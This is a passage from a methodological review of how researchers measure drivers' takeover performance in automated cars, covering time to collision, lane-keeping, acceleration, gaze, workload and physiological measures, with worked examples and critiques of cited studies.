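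Comparing the crash rates of two systems is even harder. An experiment needs about 435 drivers in each group to have an 80 percent chance (the statistical power) of distinguishing a crash rate of 5 percent from one of 10 percent at the 5 percent significance level. With 16 drivers per group, if one group had no crashes, the other would need at least five for the difference to be significant. At the same significance level and power, about 39 drivers per group would be enough to detect a 0.89-second difference in minimum TTC, if TTC varies as much as it did in the data of Happee and colleagues. This greater sensitivity is the main practical reason for using TTC.

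Karimi and colleagues calculated a statistical power of 97.3 percent for the emergency part of their experiment, which had ten drivers per group. That figure cannot apply to crashes, because even if three of the ten drivers in one group crashed and none in the other did, the difference would give p = 0.21.

Experimenters can make crashes more informative by staging a situation in which about half the drivers fail. Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, borrowed a scenario in which 59 percent of drivers had crashed in an earlier experiment. Participants read a text on a side screen while the car drove itself at 110 km/h. Two seconds after the text stopped, the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car 8 seconds away. Two faster vehicles were approaching in the left lane, and the first was in the driver's blind spot 3 seconds after the takeover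 request. Each driver faced the emergency only once, which avoided the practice effects of repeated takeovers. Of the 113 drivers analysed, 50 crashed.

Most of those who crashed hit the first of the overtaking vehicles. TTC to the stationary car would not have measured that danger, and Schnebelen and colleagues chose collision as their outcome partly because it covered all the vehicles at once. With this outcome, though, a driver who merged with centimetres to spare counts as a success, just like one who stopped calmly and waited. The analysis also left out five participants because of technical problems or improper takeovers, which included losing control of the car and never responding to the request. Some of those cases would count as failures on a real road.

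Schnebelen and colleagues tried to predict the collisions from the drivers' abilities. The participants took nine tests of attention, memory and coordination, and reported their age and driving experience. A statistical search selected five of the 15 resulting variables, and the model built on them classified 80 of the 113 drivers correctly (70.8 percent). Drivers did better if they could remember longer sequences of positions on a grid, were good at following a moving ball with a mouse, and drove more kilometres a year. Strong scores on two tests of inhibition, the ability to ignore distractions or cancel an action, went with more collisions. The researchers suggest that drivers with these scores may have concentrated so well on the text that they shut out the traffic.

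The accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing "no collision" for everyone would have been right for 56 percent of the drivers, and the model correctly classified only 30 of the 50 who crashed. The search also compared more than 32,000 combinations of variables on the same 113 people, which tends to overstate the accuracy of the best combination. A check with shuffled data supported the final five variables, but it did not repeat the search. The result justifies testing abilities again in a new group and a different scenario. It also suggests that small experiments can differ in their crash counts simply because of who took part.

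Near-crashes are more common than crashes and so provide more data, but they are hard to define in most takeover experiments. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) reports that SHRP 2, a large American study that recorded ordinary people's driving, contains about 2,000 verified crashes and 7,000 near-crashes. SHRP 2 defines a near-crash as an event that required an evasive manoeuvre. That definition doesn't work in most takeover experiments, because a blocked lane requires an evasive manoeuvre from every participant. Researchers have to use a threshold instead, such as a TTC below 1 second, and the number of near-crashes they count then depends on their rule for when the car is clear of the obstacle.

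### Does a low TTC predict real crashes?

TTC can stand in for crashes only if drives with a low TTC are closer to crashing. *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018) describes a disagreement about this. Some researchers regard near-crashes and crashes as separate kinds of event, while others hold that a near-crash becomes a crash when nobody takes evasive action. If the first group is right, a driver who regularly comes close to crashing but always avoids it may simply be skilled.

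One test of TTC is whether it can distinguish real crashes from ordinary driving in recordings. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, tested a two-dimensional version that includes sideways motion. They counted a warning whenever TTC fell below a threshold, which they set to catch at least 90 percent of the dangerous events. With crashes and near-crashes from 100 instrumented cars, about 80 percent of the safe drives passed without a false alarm. With crashes from SHRP 2, only 52 percent did. Two other measures calculated from the vehicles' motion also fell, to about 45 percent.

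This is weak evidence that TTC predicts crashes in general. Li, Zhong and colleagues attribute such failures to the assumption of constant motion, which breaks down when road users brake, turn or react to one another. The assumption is more accurate in a staged takeover, where the obstacle is stationary and directly ahead. The test also used TTC to distinguish danger from safety across all kinds of traffic, whereas takeover researchers usually compare groups of drivers in one identical scene. No comparable validation exists for evasive manoeuvres after automated driving, and Happee and colleagues called for one using recordings of real driving.

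Measures that take more of the context into account may predict crashes better. In *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures*, Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate how unusually small the gap between two vehicles is for the circumstances. In the SHRP 2 test, it raised no false alarm in 77 percent of safe drives. A model that Li, Zhong and colleagues trained on sequences leading up to crashes reached 86 percent. Both models are harder to interpret than a simple ratio such as time to collision, which is a distance divided by a speed.

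There is also no agreed value below which TTC becomes dangerous. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), a position paper on crash prediction, notes that many events with a TTC under 1.5 seconds end safely, and concludes that surrogate measures can rank events by severity but cannot give the absolute risk of a crash. By that reasoning, takeover researchers could claim that drivers came closer to the obstacle after automated driving than after manual driving, but could not convert a shortfall of 0.89 seconds into a number of additional crashes.

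### Long TTC through hard braking

A driver can lengthen TTC by braking, because TTC is distance divided by speed. At 19 metres from the obstacle, a car doing 30 m/s has a TTC of 0.6 seconds and a car doing 10 m/s has 1.9 seconds. A study that ranks takeovers by TTC may therefore give high scores to drivers who panic and brake hard, even if the car behind then hits them.

Du and colleagues showed participants film clips chosen to produce different emotions, then gave them 4 seconds to avoid a hazard. Those in a negative mood accelerated, braked or swerved more violently, but their minimum TTC was no worse, and the researchers suggest that abrupt braking may have kept it up. The group with the highest average peak acceleration, 6.56 m/s², also had the longest TTC, 0.98 seconds, and the group with the lowest peak, 3.95 m/s², had the shortest, 0.67 seconds. The differences in TTC were not significant,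 so the pattern is only weak evidence of a trade-off between smooth driving and a longer TTC.

In Karimi's experiment, the drivers who could take over with the pedals had by far the longest TTC. Harder braking may explain some of that, but the published results include no acceleration figures for the emergency, so readers cannot check. The pedal group also acted 1.45 seconds sooner than the button group, which alone could account for much of the 1.72-second difference in TTC.

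In the data of Happee and colleagues, however, drivers who braked harder after automation tended to have a slightly shorter TTC (a correlation of about 0.25 in size). Drivers who responded late had to brake hard and still had short TTCs, and traffic also caused both. Harsh braking in these manoeuvres more often indicated a bad takeover than hid one.

Hard braking may itself also be a sign of risk. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, compared hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto with about ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Stretches of road with more hard braking had more crashes, even after the study adjusted for road type, ramps and number of lanes. The relationship was far stronger in Virginia (regression coefficient 0.23) than in California (0.02). Because the study compared places, it does not show that drivers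 who brake hard are more likely to crash. A badly designed junction, for example, can cause both hard braking and crashes.

Braking hard may also be the right decision when the lane ahead is blocked. It makes any collision less severe and gives the driver more time to look for a gap. The TTC to the obstacle increases, but this measure does not cover the vehicle behind. Reporting peak deceleration and the following vehicle's minimum TTC as well would show whether the driver had removed the danger or shifted it to the vehicle behind.

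## Lateral control, speed and stability

A driver can pass an obstacle with plenty of room and still weave across the lane afterward. Researchers therefore also judge takeover quality by how steadily the car holds its lane, how the driver uses the wheel and pedals, and how sharply the car's speed and direction change.

### Position in the lane

Let y be the distance from the centre of the car to the centre of its lane, positive to the left and negative to the right. The standard deviation of lateral position (SDLP) is the spread of the n recorded values of y around their own average, ȳ:

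SDLP = √( Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² / (n − 1) )

The standard deviation of lateral position (SDLP) appeared in 19 of the 71 papers that Cao and colleagues reviewed, more than any other indicator of vehicle control. A high SDLP usually means that the car weaved.

Because SDLP measures spread around the driver's own average position, a driver who stays a constant half metre left of centre has an SDLP of zero. The mean lane offset, Σ|yᵢ| / n, reveals this error. It uses absolute values because otherwise a driver who spends half the time 0.3 metres left of centre and half 0.3 metres right would have a mean offset of zero. The maximum lane offset is the largest |yᵢ| and shows how close the car came to leaving its lane. Either offset can be high for a good reason, such as moving over to leave more room for a truck.

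All three indicators assume that the driver means to stay in one lane. Suppose a driver spends half the measurement window in each of two lanes whose centres are 3.5 metres apart. The average position is then on the line between the lanes. A driver who keeps to the centre of each lane is 1.75 metres from that average, so the standard deviation of lateral position (SDLP) is about 1.75 metres. Weaving within each lane with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres raises SDLP only to 1.76 metres, and doubling the weaving to 0.4 metres raises it only to 1.80 metres. If the driver instead spends a tenth of the window in the second lane, SDLP is about 1.05 metres. SDLP therefore mostly reflects when the driver changed lanes.

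Many takeover experiments require a lane change. In each of the nine takeovers in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, drivers had to pull out, pass a collision and pull back in. Measuring y from the nearest lane centre does not solve the problem, because y then jumps from 1.75 to −1.75 metres as the car crosses the line. SDLP is useful only before and after the lane change. For the lane change itself, researchers can measure how far the car overshoots the centre of the new lane, as Happee and colleagues did.

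Ansar and Farooq (2024), in *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, used an index that does not depend on the lane. They recorded how far the car moved sideways between successive readings over 4 seconds, then divided the standard deviation of these movements by their mean. A high value is supposed to mean instability. A smooth lane change lasting the full 4 seconds scores about 0.5 because the sideways speed rises and then falls, while a car that drifts off the road at a constant rate scores zero. A car that holds its position almost perfectly and makes one tiny correction can score higher than either, because the index measures variation only relative to the average movement.

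### Faster takeovers without better lane keeping

Lane position and response time can change independently. In *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues trained 48 newly licensed drivers in one of three ways, then tested them in simulated takeovers at roadworks and in fog. The basic group learned only how to operate the system. The knowledge group also studied its limits and the driver's responsibilities. The practice group received the same lessons and rehearsed the takeover four times with feedback.

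The knowledge group switched the automation off 0.85 seconds sooner than the basic group, but its mean lane offset was not significantly different. The practice group was 0.82 seconds faster than the basic group and also stayed 0.11 metres closer to the lane centre. Judged by response time alone, the two longer courses would have seemed equally good. In Zeeb's 2016 experiment, by contrast, reading and watching videos worsened lane keeping but hardly delayed the driver's intervention.

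The evidence that practice improved lane keeping is weak because the practice group did not differ significantly from the knowledge group. Measurement ran from when the driver switched the automation off to the end of the fog or roadworks, so the averages for drivers who took over sooner included more of the easy driving beforehand. The roadworks also required a lane change, which complicates any measure of distance from the lane centre.

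*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) cites research in which drivers who were more aware of their surroundings put their hands back on the wheel sooner. But greater awareness did not reliably reduce their peak acceleration or their largest deviation from the road.

### Steering and pedals

The simplest steering indicator is steering variability, the standard deviation of the steering-wheel angle. A high value suggests that the driver was correcting heavily, but bends and lane changes also raise it. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, therefore analysed steering at roadworks, where drivers had to change lanes, separately from steering in fog, rain and tunnels, where they did not.

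The steering reversal rate is the number of times per minute that the driver turns the wheel one way and then back. Researchers choose an angle threshold and a time window, and count a reversal only if the wheel turns by at least the threshold in one direction and then the other within that window. Suppose that over 10 seconds a driver turns the wheel 4 degrees left, 5 right, 2 left, 6 right and 5 left. With a threshold of 2 degrees, each change of direction counts, which makes four reversals, or 24 per minute. With a threshold of 3 degrees, the 2-degree turn does not count and only two reversals remain, or 12 per minute. A short time window would also exclude slow corrections.

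Cao and colleagues cite SAE International guidance that links a higher steering reversal rate to distraction. Strong wind or a winding road can also raise the rate, and a driver who is not looking at the road may make no corrections and have a low rate. Some studies report the total number of reversals during the event instead of a rate, which gives higher values to drivers who take longer to finish it.

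Steering entropy measures how unpredictable the steering is. In the usual method, the analyst predicts each steering angle from the three before it, assuming that the wheel keeps moving smoothly, and sorts the prediction errors into nine bins. The width of the bins comes from the same driver's errors in an ordinary drive. If pᵢ is the share of errors in bin i, then:

Steering entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₉ pᵢ

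Steering entropy is 0 if all the prediction errors fall in one bin and 1 if they are spread evenly over all nine. A high value is supposed to indicate distraction or workload. Cao and colleagues cite an experiment that compared steering entropy in ordinary manual driving and after a takeover. The experimenters concluded that the takeover caused a sudden surge in workload. But a swerve is hard to predict from the steering just before it, even if the driver is calm, so the manoeuvre itself may account for some of the increase in entropy.

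The word "entropy" also refers to different calculations. *Assessing the Effects of Modalities of Takeover Request* uses approximate entropy for both steering angle and pedal torque. Approximate entropy measures how often short sequences of readings that resemble each other still do when each is extended by one reading. Researchers cannot compare its values with those of steering entropy.

Researchers record the brake pedal's maximum input, its speed or the number of times the driver brakes. High values suggest an abrupt takeover. The same pedal position can slow one car more than another, so deceleration is easier to compare between studies.

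### Speed, acceleration and jerk

In the table, v is speed, a₁ is acceleration along the road, a₂ is sideways acceleration, and t is time. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes.

| Indicator | Formula | Usual meaning of a high value | When that meaning fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean speed | v̄ = Σvᵢ / n | The driver did not slow for the hazard | Keeping pace with traffic was safer |
| Speed variation | √( Σ(vᵢ − v̄)² / (n − 1) ) | Uneven speed control | The driver had to stop |
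| Peak longitudinal acceleration | largest \|a₁\| | Harsh braking or accelerating | The distance was too short for gentle braking |
| Peak lateral acceleration | largest \|a₂\| | Violent steering | The road curved |
| Peak resultant acceleration | largest √(a₁² + a₂²) | The car was near the limit of its grip | Every safe manoeuvre was a hard one |
| Peak jerk | largest \|Δa / Δt\| | An abrupt, uncomfortable manoeuvre | Braking had to build up quickly |

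The standard deviation of speed can make a failed takeover look more stable than a successful one. A driver who brakes steadily from 120 km/h to a stop in front of a wreck has a standard deviation of 9.6 m/s, while a driver who hits the wreck without braking has one of zero up to the impact. *Ozone* (2026), a paper that presents a platform for transport research, describes a takeover experiment that measured longitudinal stability by the standard deviation of speed, averaged over ten scenarios. These included cut-ins and sudden braking by the vehicle ahead, where drivers who braked correctly would appear less stable.

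Lateral acceleration depends on the road as well as the driver. In the experiment by Karimi and colleagues, the test track's ramp had curves with a radius of 200 metres and a speed limit of 70 km/h (19.4 m/s). A car that followed these curves perfectly at that speed would have a lateral acceleration of 19.4² / 200, or 1.9 m/s².

Resultant acceleration combines braking and steering, which share the grip of the same tyres. Researchers usually calculate it with the formula in the table. Cao and colleagues call it the geometric mean of the two accelerations, but that would be zero for a driver who brakes without steering. Researchers should calculate the resultant at each moment and then take the largest value. If a driver brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s² and, two seconds later, steers at 6 m/s² without braking, the peak resultant is 8 m/s², whereas combining the two separate peaks would give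 10 m/s².

Ansar and Farooq cite the 2014 experiment by Radlmayr and colleagues for a rule that a takeover is unsatisfactory if the combined acceleration exceeds 11 m/s². The cars in that experiment could brake at no more than about 11 m/s², so the rule can identify only drivers who used all the available grip. Gold and Du reported group averages of peak acceleration that were all below 7 m/s².

Karimi and colleagues found that peak resultant acceleration during ordinary merging and exiting was highest among drivers who took over by turning the wheel. They suggest that lateral control may demand more mental effort. But turning the wheel to switch off the automation also pushes the car sideways, and the peak was taken from the 5 seconds after the takeover, so some of the difference may come from the way the system switches off.

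Low jerk makes a ride more comfortable, but it lengthens the stopping distance in an emergency. When braking from 120 km/h to a stop at up to 8 m/s², a driver who takes 2 seconds to reach that deceleration (a jerk of 4 m/s³) needs about 24 metres more than one who takes half a second (16 m/s³). Jerk is also sensitive to noise, because dividing by a short time step magnifies small measurement errors in acceleration.

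### When hard braking is the right response

Cao and colleagues note that some researchers use maximum brake input as a measure because sudden, intense braking is considered dangerous in everyday driving. However, a takeover may require such braking. Cao and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers pressed the brake harder when the time budget was shorter, so the scenario itself can cause hard braking.

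Data from real roads also show that hard braking largely reflects the traffic situation. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, analysed 6,206 takeovers from Level 2 systems. Peak deceleration was higher when the car was closing faster on the vehicle ahead (rank correlation 0.61) and lower when the TTC at takeover was longer (−0.50). This may not fully apply to Level 3, because Level 2 drivers are supposed to watch the road and often take over without a request. Wang and Zhou also excluded lane changes, turns and planned stops, in which braking has other causes.

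One answer to the objection is to compare the driver's braking with the braking the situation required. For a vehicle ahead that keeps its speed, the required deceleration is c² / (2s), where c is the closing speed and s is the gap. A car closing at 10 m/s with a gap of 20 metres needs 2.5 m/s², so braking at 7 m/s² is far more than necessary. At 20 m/s with a gap of 30 metres, it needs 6.7 m/s², so the same braking is about right. Wang and Zhou made this kind of comparison and found that drivers generally braked harder than the minimum, particularly in takeovers that involved the brake.

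The comparison can hide a late response, because the required deceleration rises while the driver waits. In Radlmayr's scenario, it is only 2.4 m/s² at the takeover request but 8.3 m/s² after 5 seconds. A driver who brakes at 8.3 m/s² after 5 seconds is therefore braking only as hard as necessary by then, while a driver who brakes that hard after 3 seconds is overreacting, with twice the necessary force. Both have the same peak deceleration. Reporting the required deceleration at the request and again at the first braking input would distinguish them.

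Researchers can estimate the required steering in a similar way. If the driver must move sideways by a distance w in a time T, accelerating sideways for the first half of that time and decelerating for the second, the lateral acceleration is 4w / T². A move of 3.5 metres requires 1.6 m/s² over 3 seconds but 6.2 m/s² over 1.5 seconds. Neither formula is enough to determine which manoeuvre the driver should have chosen. If the next lane is free, a gentle swerve may need no braking, and if a truck is close behind, even the required braking may be dangerous.

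### Where the measurement window starts and ends

Nearly every indicator of vehicle control depends on the time window over which it is measured. Suppose a driver takes over, holds the lane perfectly for 2 seconds, moves 3.5 metres sideways at a steady rate over the next 4 seconds and then holds the new lane perfectly. The table gives the standard deviation of lateral position (SDLP) for this drive in five windows.

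| Window after the takeover | SDLP |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 s | 0.57 m |
| 0 to 5 s | 0.87 m |
| 0 to 10 s | 1.46 m |
| 0 to 20 s | 1.25 m |
| 6 to 16 s | 0 m |

Published studies use windows of different lengths. Ansar and Farooq used 4 seconds, Karimi and colleagues used 5 seconds, and Riahi Samani and Mishra used 10 seconds in a study of commercial drivers.

Window length also matters when nobody changes lanes. If a car drifts sideways at a steady 0.05 m/s, its SDLP is 0.07 metres over 5 seconds but 0.29 metres over 20. Researchers should therefore compare SDLP only between windows of equal length.

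A measurement window can also end at a fixed place, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, where it ended with the fog or roadworks. Every driver then covers the same road, but slower drivers take longer. If the window has a fixed duration instead, faster drivers cover more road. In 10 seconds, a driver who has slowed to 10 m/s covers 100 metres, while one still travelling at 30 m/s covers 300 metres, which may include a bend that the slower driver has not reached.

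The point at which measurement starts also matters. In Wang and Zhou's takeovers with braking or steering, 65.6 percent of drivers had begun to act before the system switched off. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, so starting at switch-off usually causes little error. The error can be larger if drivers first press a button and give their first deliberate input several seconds later, as in the experiment by Peng and colleagues.

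Drivers who re-engage the automation end the manual period themselves. In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, a voice asked drivers to do this once they had passed each event, so the length of the manual period depended partly on how quickly each driver complied. A driver who hands back control quickly looks steadier, whether or not researchers stop measuring at that point. If they stop, the window is shorter and SDLP tends to be lower. If they keep a fixed window, it includes driving by the automation. A driver who weaves with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres for 5 seconds and then hands over to a system that weaves by 0.05 metres has an SDLP of about 0.22 metres over the full 10 seconds, assuming the same average position. Leaving such drivers out could bias the sample, since those who found manual control hardest may be the first to hand it back. Experimenters can avoid this problem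 by making automation unavailable for a fixed time or distance after the takeover.

### How long until driving is stable again

Stabilisation time is how long the driver takes to return to steady manual driving after a takeover. Researchers have used several criteria to decide when it ends, and their results range from a few seconds to more than five minutes.

Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, examined when driving becomes stable after a takeover. They pooled 704 takeovers from two simulator experiments in which drivers played a puzzle game on a phone while the car drove through a city. They calculated steering variability and mean speed in windows that started every 2 seconds, up to 12 seconds after the takeover. They counted a measure as stable from the first window that did not differ significantly from any later one. Steering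 variability became stable in the window starting 8 seconds after the takeover. Mean speed became stable in the window starting at 10 seconds when windows were 2 seconds long, and at 8 seconds when they were 5 seconds long.

The comparisons tabulated in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* show that these speed results depend on very narrow statistical margins. With 2-second windows, speed rose by 0.24 m/s between the windows starting at 8 and 10 seconds, which was just significant (p = 0.049). With 5-second windows, the rise was 0.17 m/s and not significant (p = 0.22), so the 8-second window counted as stable. But speed then rose by another 0.19 m/s between the windows starting at 10 and 12 seconds, which was significant (p = 0.048), so by the same rule speed was unstable again at 10 seconds.

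A more basic weakness is that the rule depends on the number of takeovers. In a small study, few differences would be significant, so drivers would appear to stabilise almost at once. The rule also does not compare drivers with a manual baseline, so a driver who weaves equally badly from the eighth second onwards counts as stable. Because the takeovers included pedestrian crossings, a lane change and parking at the end of the trip, some of the changes in speed and steering came from the task.

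Gruden and colleagues also summarise earlier work that used other criteria. Kim and colleagues asked drivers to say "stable" when they felt in full control, and the average times in three experiments were 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds. Drivers may say it some time after the car has become steady. Riahi Samani and Mishra found that most of the effect of a takeover request appeared in the first 10 seconds and was much weaker after 20. Zhang, Fard and colleagues measured how long drivers strayed out of their lane. About a quarter of them did so for more than 10 seconds in every minute, for over five minutes, which an average over all drivers could hide.

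Different non-driving tasks can affect different stages of the recovery. In an experiment by Choi and colleagues, which Gruden and colleagues also describe, a mentally demanding task delayed the lane change, while a visually demanding one made steering more variable after the car had crossed into the new lane. Measurements that stopped at the lane change would have missed the effect of the visual task.

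Wang and Zhou counted a conflict as over once TTC had returned to its value before the takeover, or the car had stopped closing on the vehicle ahead, for at least one second. Among 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing when the system switched off, the median time to this point was 2.1 seconds, and about three-quarters of the conflicts were over within 5 seconds. These estimates assume that conflicts that dropped out of the recording early would have ended like the others. The times are short partly because the criterion requires only that the danger has passed, and the driver may still be steering unevenly.

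Gruden and colleagues argue that 8 to 10 seconds is longer than the roughly 6 seconds of warning that experimenters usually give, so drivers may not stabilise the car before an impact. They recommend a warning about as long as response and stabilisation combined. This rule is cautious, because drivers can avoid a crash without being stable. Happee and colleagues analysed 243 evasive manoeuvres, and only four ended in a collision, although drivers had just 5 or 7 seconds. Stabilisation time matters more after the obstacle, when a driver who is still weaving may reach, for example, a sharp bend or a second hazard.

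## Gaze, decisions, workload and comfort

Vehicle data show where the car went and how hard the driver braked or steered, but not whether the driver knew what was in the next lane. So researchers also record where drivers look, judge whether they chose a suitable manoeuvre, ask them how the takeover felt and measure bodily responses such as heart rate.

### Looking and knowing

*Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) quotes the usual definition of situation awareness, which Endsley published in 1988, as perceiving things, comprehending what they mean and projecting what they will do next. A driver who notices headlights in the mirror has perceived a car. The driver comprehends the situation by recognising that the car is faster, and projects by expecting it to draw level in four seconds.

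Researchers can test this knowledge by freezing the simulator and asking the driver where the other vehicles are, but the freeze interrupts the takeover they want to measure. Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, instead combined pupil area, the duration of fixations (pauses of the gaze) and the duration of saccades in the 5 seconds before the request into one awareness score. A model that included this score classified drivers' reaction times correctly in 81.8 percent of test cases, and no other input contributed more. The test set was only a fifth of 108 takeovers, so this is about 18 correct out of 22. The drivers were also watching videos, reading news or sending messages during those 5 seconds. The type of task changed all three eye measures but not the reaction time, so the score may reflect how people look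 at a screen as much as what they know about the traffic.

Mirror checks are more relevant to lane changes. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, cite an experiment in which drivers' hands reached the wheel after 1.5 seconds on average, but they first checked their mirrors after about 3 seconds. Researchers usually count the checks, time the first one or add up their duration. A count can mislead, because a driver who changes lane and then looks three times scores higher than one who looks once beforehand. It is more useful to record whether the driver checked shortly before the car began to move over.

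Another common measure is the percentage of time that drivers look at the road ahead. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, measured it on a public road in Gothenburg. Thirty Volvo employees sat in a car that seemed to drive itself, while a second driver steered it from the back seat with concealed controls. The median was 75 percent in manual driving and 41 percent during automation. One second after the take-over request, only 8 percent of drivers' gaze was on the road, because they had turned to the message on the instrument panel. Gaze on the road took about 15 seconds to return to the manual level. Many studies time a single early glance at the road, and that measure therefore overstates how attentive drivers are.

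Some of that delay comes from the design of the car. Drivers had to hold down two buttons while bars on the panel showed their progress, and after three-quarters of the requests they looked at the panel at least twice in 6 seconds. A high percentage is not always good, either, because a driver who stares straight ahead scores 100 percent without checking a mirror.

Horizontal gaze dispersion measures how widely a driver looks from side to side, calculated as the standard deviation of horizontal gaze direction. A driver who stares at one point has a dispersion of zero, and one who splits their time equally between the road straight ahead and a mirror 40 degrees to the side has a dispersion of about 20 degrees. Du, Yang and Zhou (2020), in *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving*, tested 102 students in eight takeovers each. A harder memory task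 reduced their gaze dispersion before the takeover request, which the researchers took as a sign of lower awareness.

After the request, however, drivers with a wider gaze tended to rate their takeovers lower, perhaps because those in difficulty had to search more. The correlation was only −0.09, accounting for less than 1 percent of the variation. A wide gaze can therefore come from an attentive driver or a struggling one, depending on when researchers measure it.

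### A good TTC without looking

Time to collision (TTC) with the obstacle ahead cannot show whether a driver missed a mirror check. Suppose a driver is travelling at 120 km/h, 233 metres from a wreck, when the takeover request comes. In the next lane, a car 50 metres behind is doing 160 km/h. The driver swerves without looking and is fully in the next lane 4 seconds after the request. The wreck is then 100 metres away, so the minimum TTC is 3.0 seconds. But the faster car is now less than 6 metres behind and will hit the driver's car in half a second unless one of the drivers reacts.

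The other driver checks the mirror, sees the car and stays in lane. This driver starts braking 3 seconds after the request, at a steady 4.5 m/s², and stops 10 metres short of the wreck, with a minimum TTC of 2.1 seconds. Ranking the two drivers by minimum TTC to the wreck would favour the one who did not check the mirror.

The following car's TTC would reveal the mistake. But if the lane had been empty, the blind lane change would have looked perfect in the vehicle data, and only a gaze recording could have distinguished it from a safe one.

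### Choosing the right manoeuvre

Decision correctness is the share of takeovers in which the driver chose an acceptable action. The driver may have to choose whether to brake or steer, which lane to take, or whether to intervene at all. In fog, for example, slowing down may be enough. Experimenters need a scene with a right answer because they have to define that answer beforehand.

Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues built such a scene in a simulator. Twenty-five drivers played a tablet game while their car travelled at 110 km/h towards a vehicle doing 58 km/h. The request to take over came 12 seconds before a collision, as a group of cars approached in the left lane at 150 km/h. If the group was 165 metres behind, it would arrive in about 15 seconds, so the driver had time to pull out. If it was 50 metres behind, it would arrive in 4.5 seconds, so the driver had to brake and let it pass.

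In a study by Eriksson and colleagues, the request to take back control was a vibration in the seat, either alone or with an image projected onto the scene. One image highlighted the slow vehicle. Another showed a green surface in the left lane if it was free and a red barrier if it was not. A third was an arrow that recommended changing lane or braking. None of the images significantly changed how quickly drivers first reacted, but drivers made more correct decisions with the coloured surface or the arrow. Measuring only the first reaction would have missed this benefit.

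Their definition of success is strict, though. When there was room to pull out, drivers succeeded only if they changed lane before the group passed. A driver who slowed down and waited would fail, although waiting was safe. This rule suits a test of whether a display helps people use a gap. In a safety study, experimenters would do better to record separately whether the choice was dangerous and whether it was the most efficient.

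### Asking the driver

Questionnaires are the easiest way to find out how a takeover felt. The best-known workload scale, the NASA Task Load Index, has six items: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and satisfaction with performance. Scales for criticality or risk often have a single item. In the simulator experiment in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, drivers rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that they had worried about an accident, and how satisfied they were with their takeover. They also moved a slider between −10 and +10 seconds to show how much more or less time they would have liked for a safe and comfortable manoeuvre.

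Such ratings depend on the person as well as the takeover. In that experiment, stable traits such as gender, patience and driving skill predicted the slider answers, and adding information about the driver's state during the takeover did not significantly improve the prediction. Researchers can reduce the influence of these traits by comparing each person's ratings across conditions.

Scoring takeovers by satisfaction can also favor careless drivers. The drivers most satisfied with their takeovers tended to be confident risk-takers who looked only briefly at the side mirrors.

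### Heart rate and skin conductance

Bodily signals do not rely on the driver's memory or judgement. Heart rate variability is the standard deviation of the time between heartbeats, so intervals of 750, 800 and 850 milliseconds give a value of 50 milliseconds. A lower value usually indicates a higher mental load. Skin conductance rises with sweating. Researchers separate its slow background level from the rapid responses to particular events, which indicate arousal.

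In the experiment with 102 students, Du and colleagues found that the signals responded at different times. Drivers blinked less with a time budget of 4 seconds than with 7 seconds, but only from the second to the fourth second after the request. The skin response was stronger with the shorter budget from the fifth to the ninth second. Heart rate differed between heavy and light traffic only from about 12 to 27 seconds after the request. A 10-second measurement window may be long enough for steering, but it would miss this difference in heart rate.

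Du and colleagues argue that these signals can reveal strain that does not show up in driving data. Traffic made no difference to their participants' driving performance, but heart rate rose by at least 2 beats per minute in 164 of 341 takeovers in heavy traffic and 129 of 342 in light traffic. The evidence is thin because the average change in heart rate did not differ significantly between heavy and light traffic, and their test on the counts assumes independent observations, although each driver contributed up to eight takeovers.

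It is also hard to tell which state a bodily signal reflects. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers’ Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles*, recorded 42 drivers in 21 takeovers each. Skin conductance in the two minutes before the request had no detectable link to workload, although earlier studies had found one. It was lower in drivers who trusted the automation more. The bodily signals predicted takeover time and quality only indirectly, through drivers' ratings of workload and trust, and these effects were very small (standardised coefficients below 0.06).

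Liang and colleagues compare four kinds of human-related measures on five criteria. They give measures that are hard to set up high ratings for "implementability", so the table lists that criterion as "effort".

| Measure | Timeliness | Robustness | Effort | Intrusiveness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on a second task | Medium | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Self-reports | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
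| Bodily signals | High | Medium | High | High | High |
| Behaviour, such as gaze | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Self-reports score low on timeliness because drivers can answer only afterwards. A second task, such as a memory test, shows how much attention the driver has to spare, but it adds to the load it is meant to measure. The high validity rating for bodily signals seems generous given the results for skin conductance. Liang and colleagues recommend using established questionnaires and combining several kinds of measure, so that the result does not depend on the weaknesses of one.

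### Awareness, spare capacity and quality

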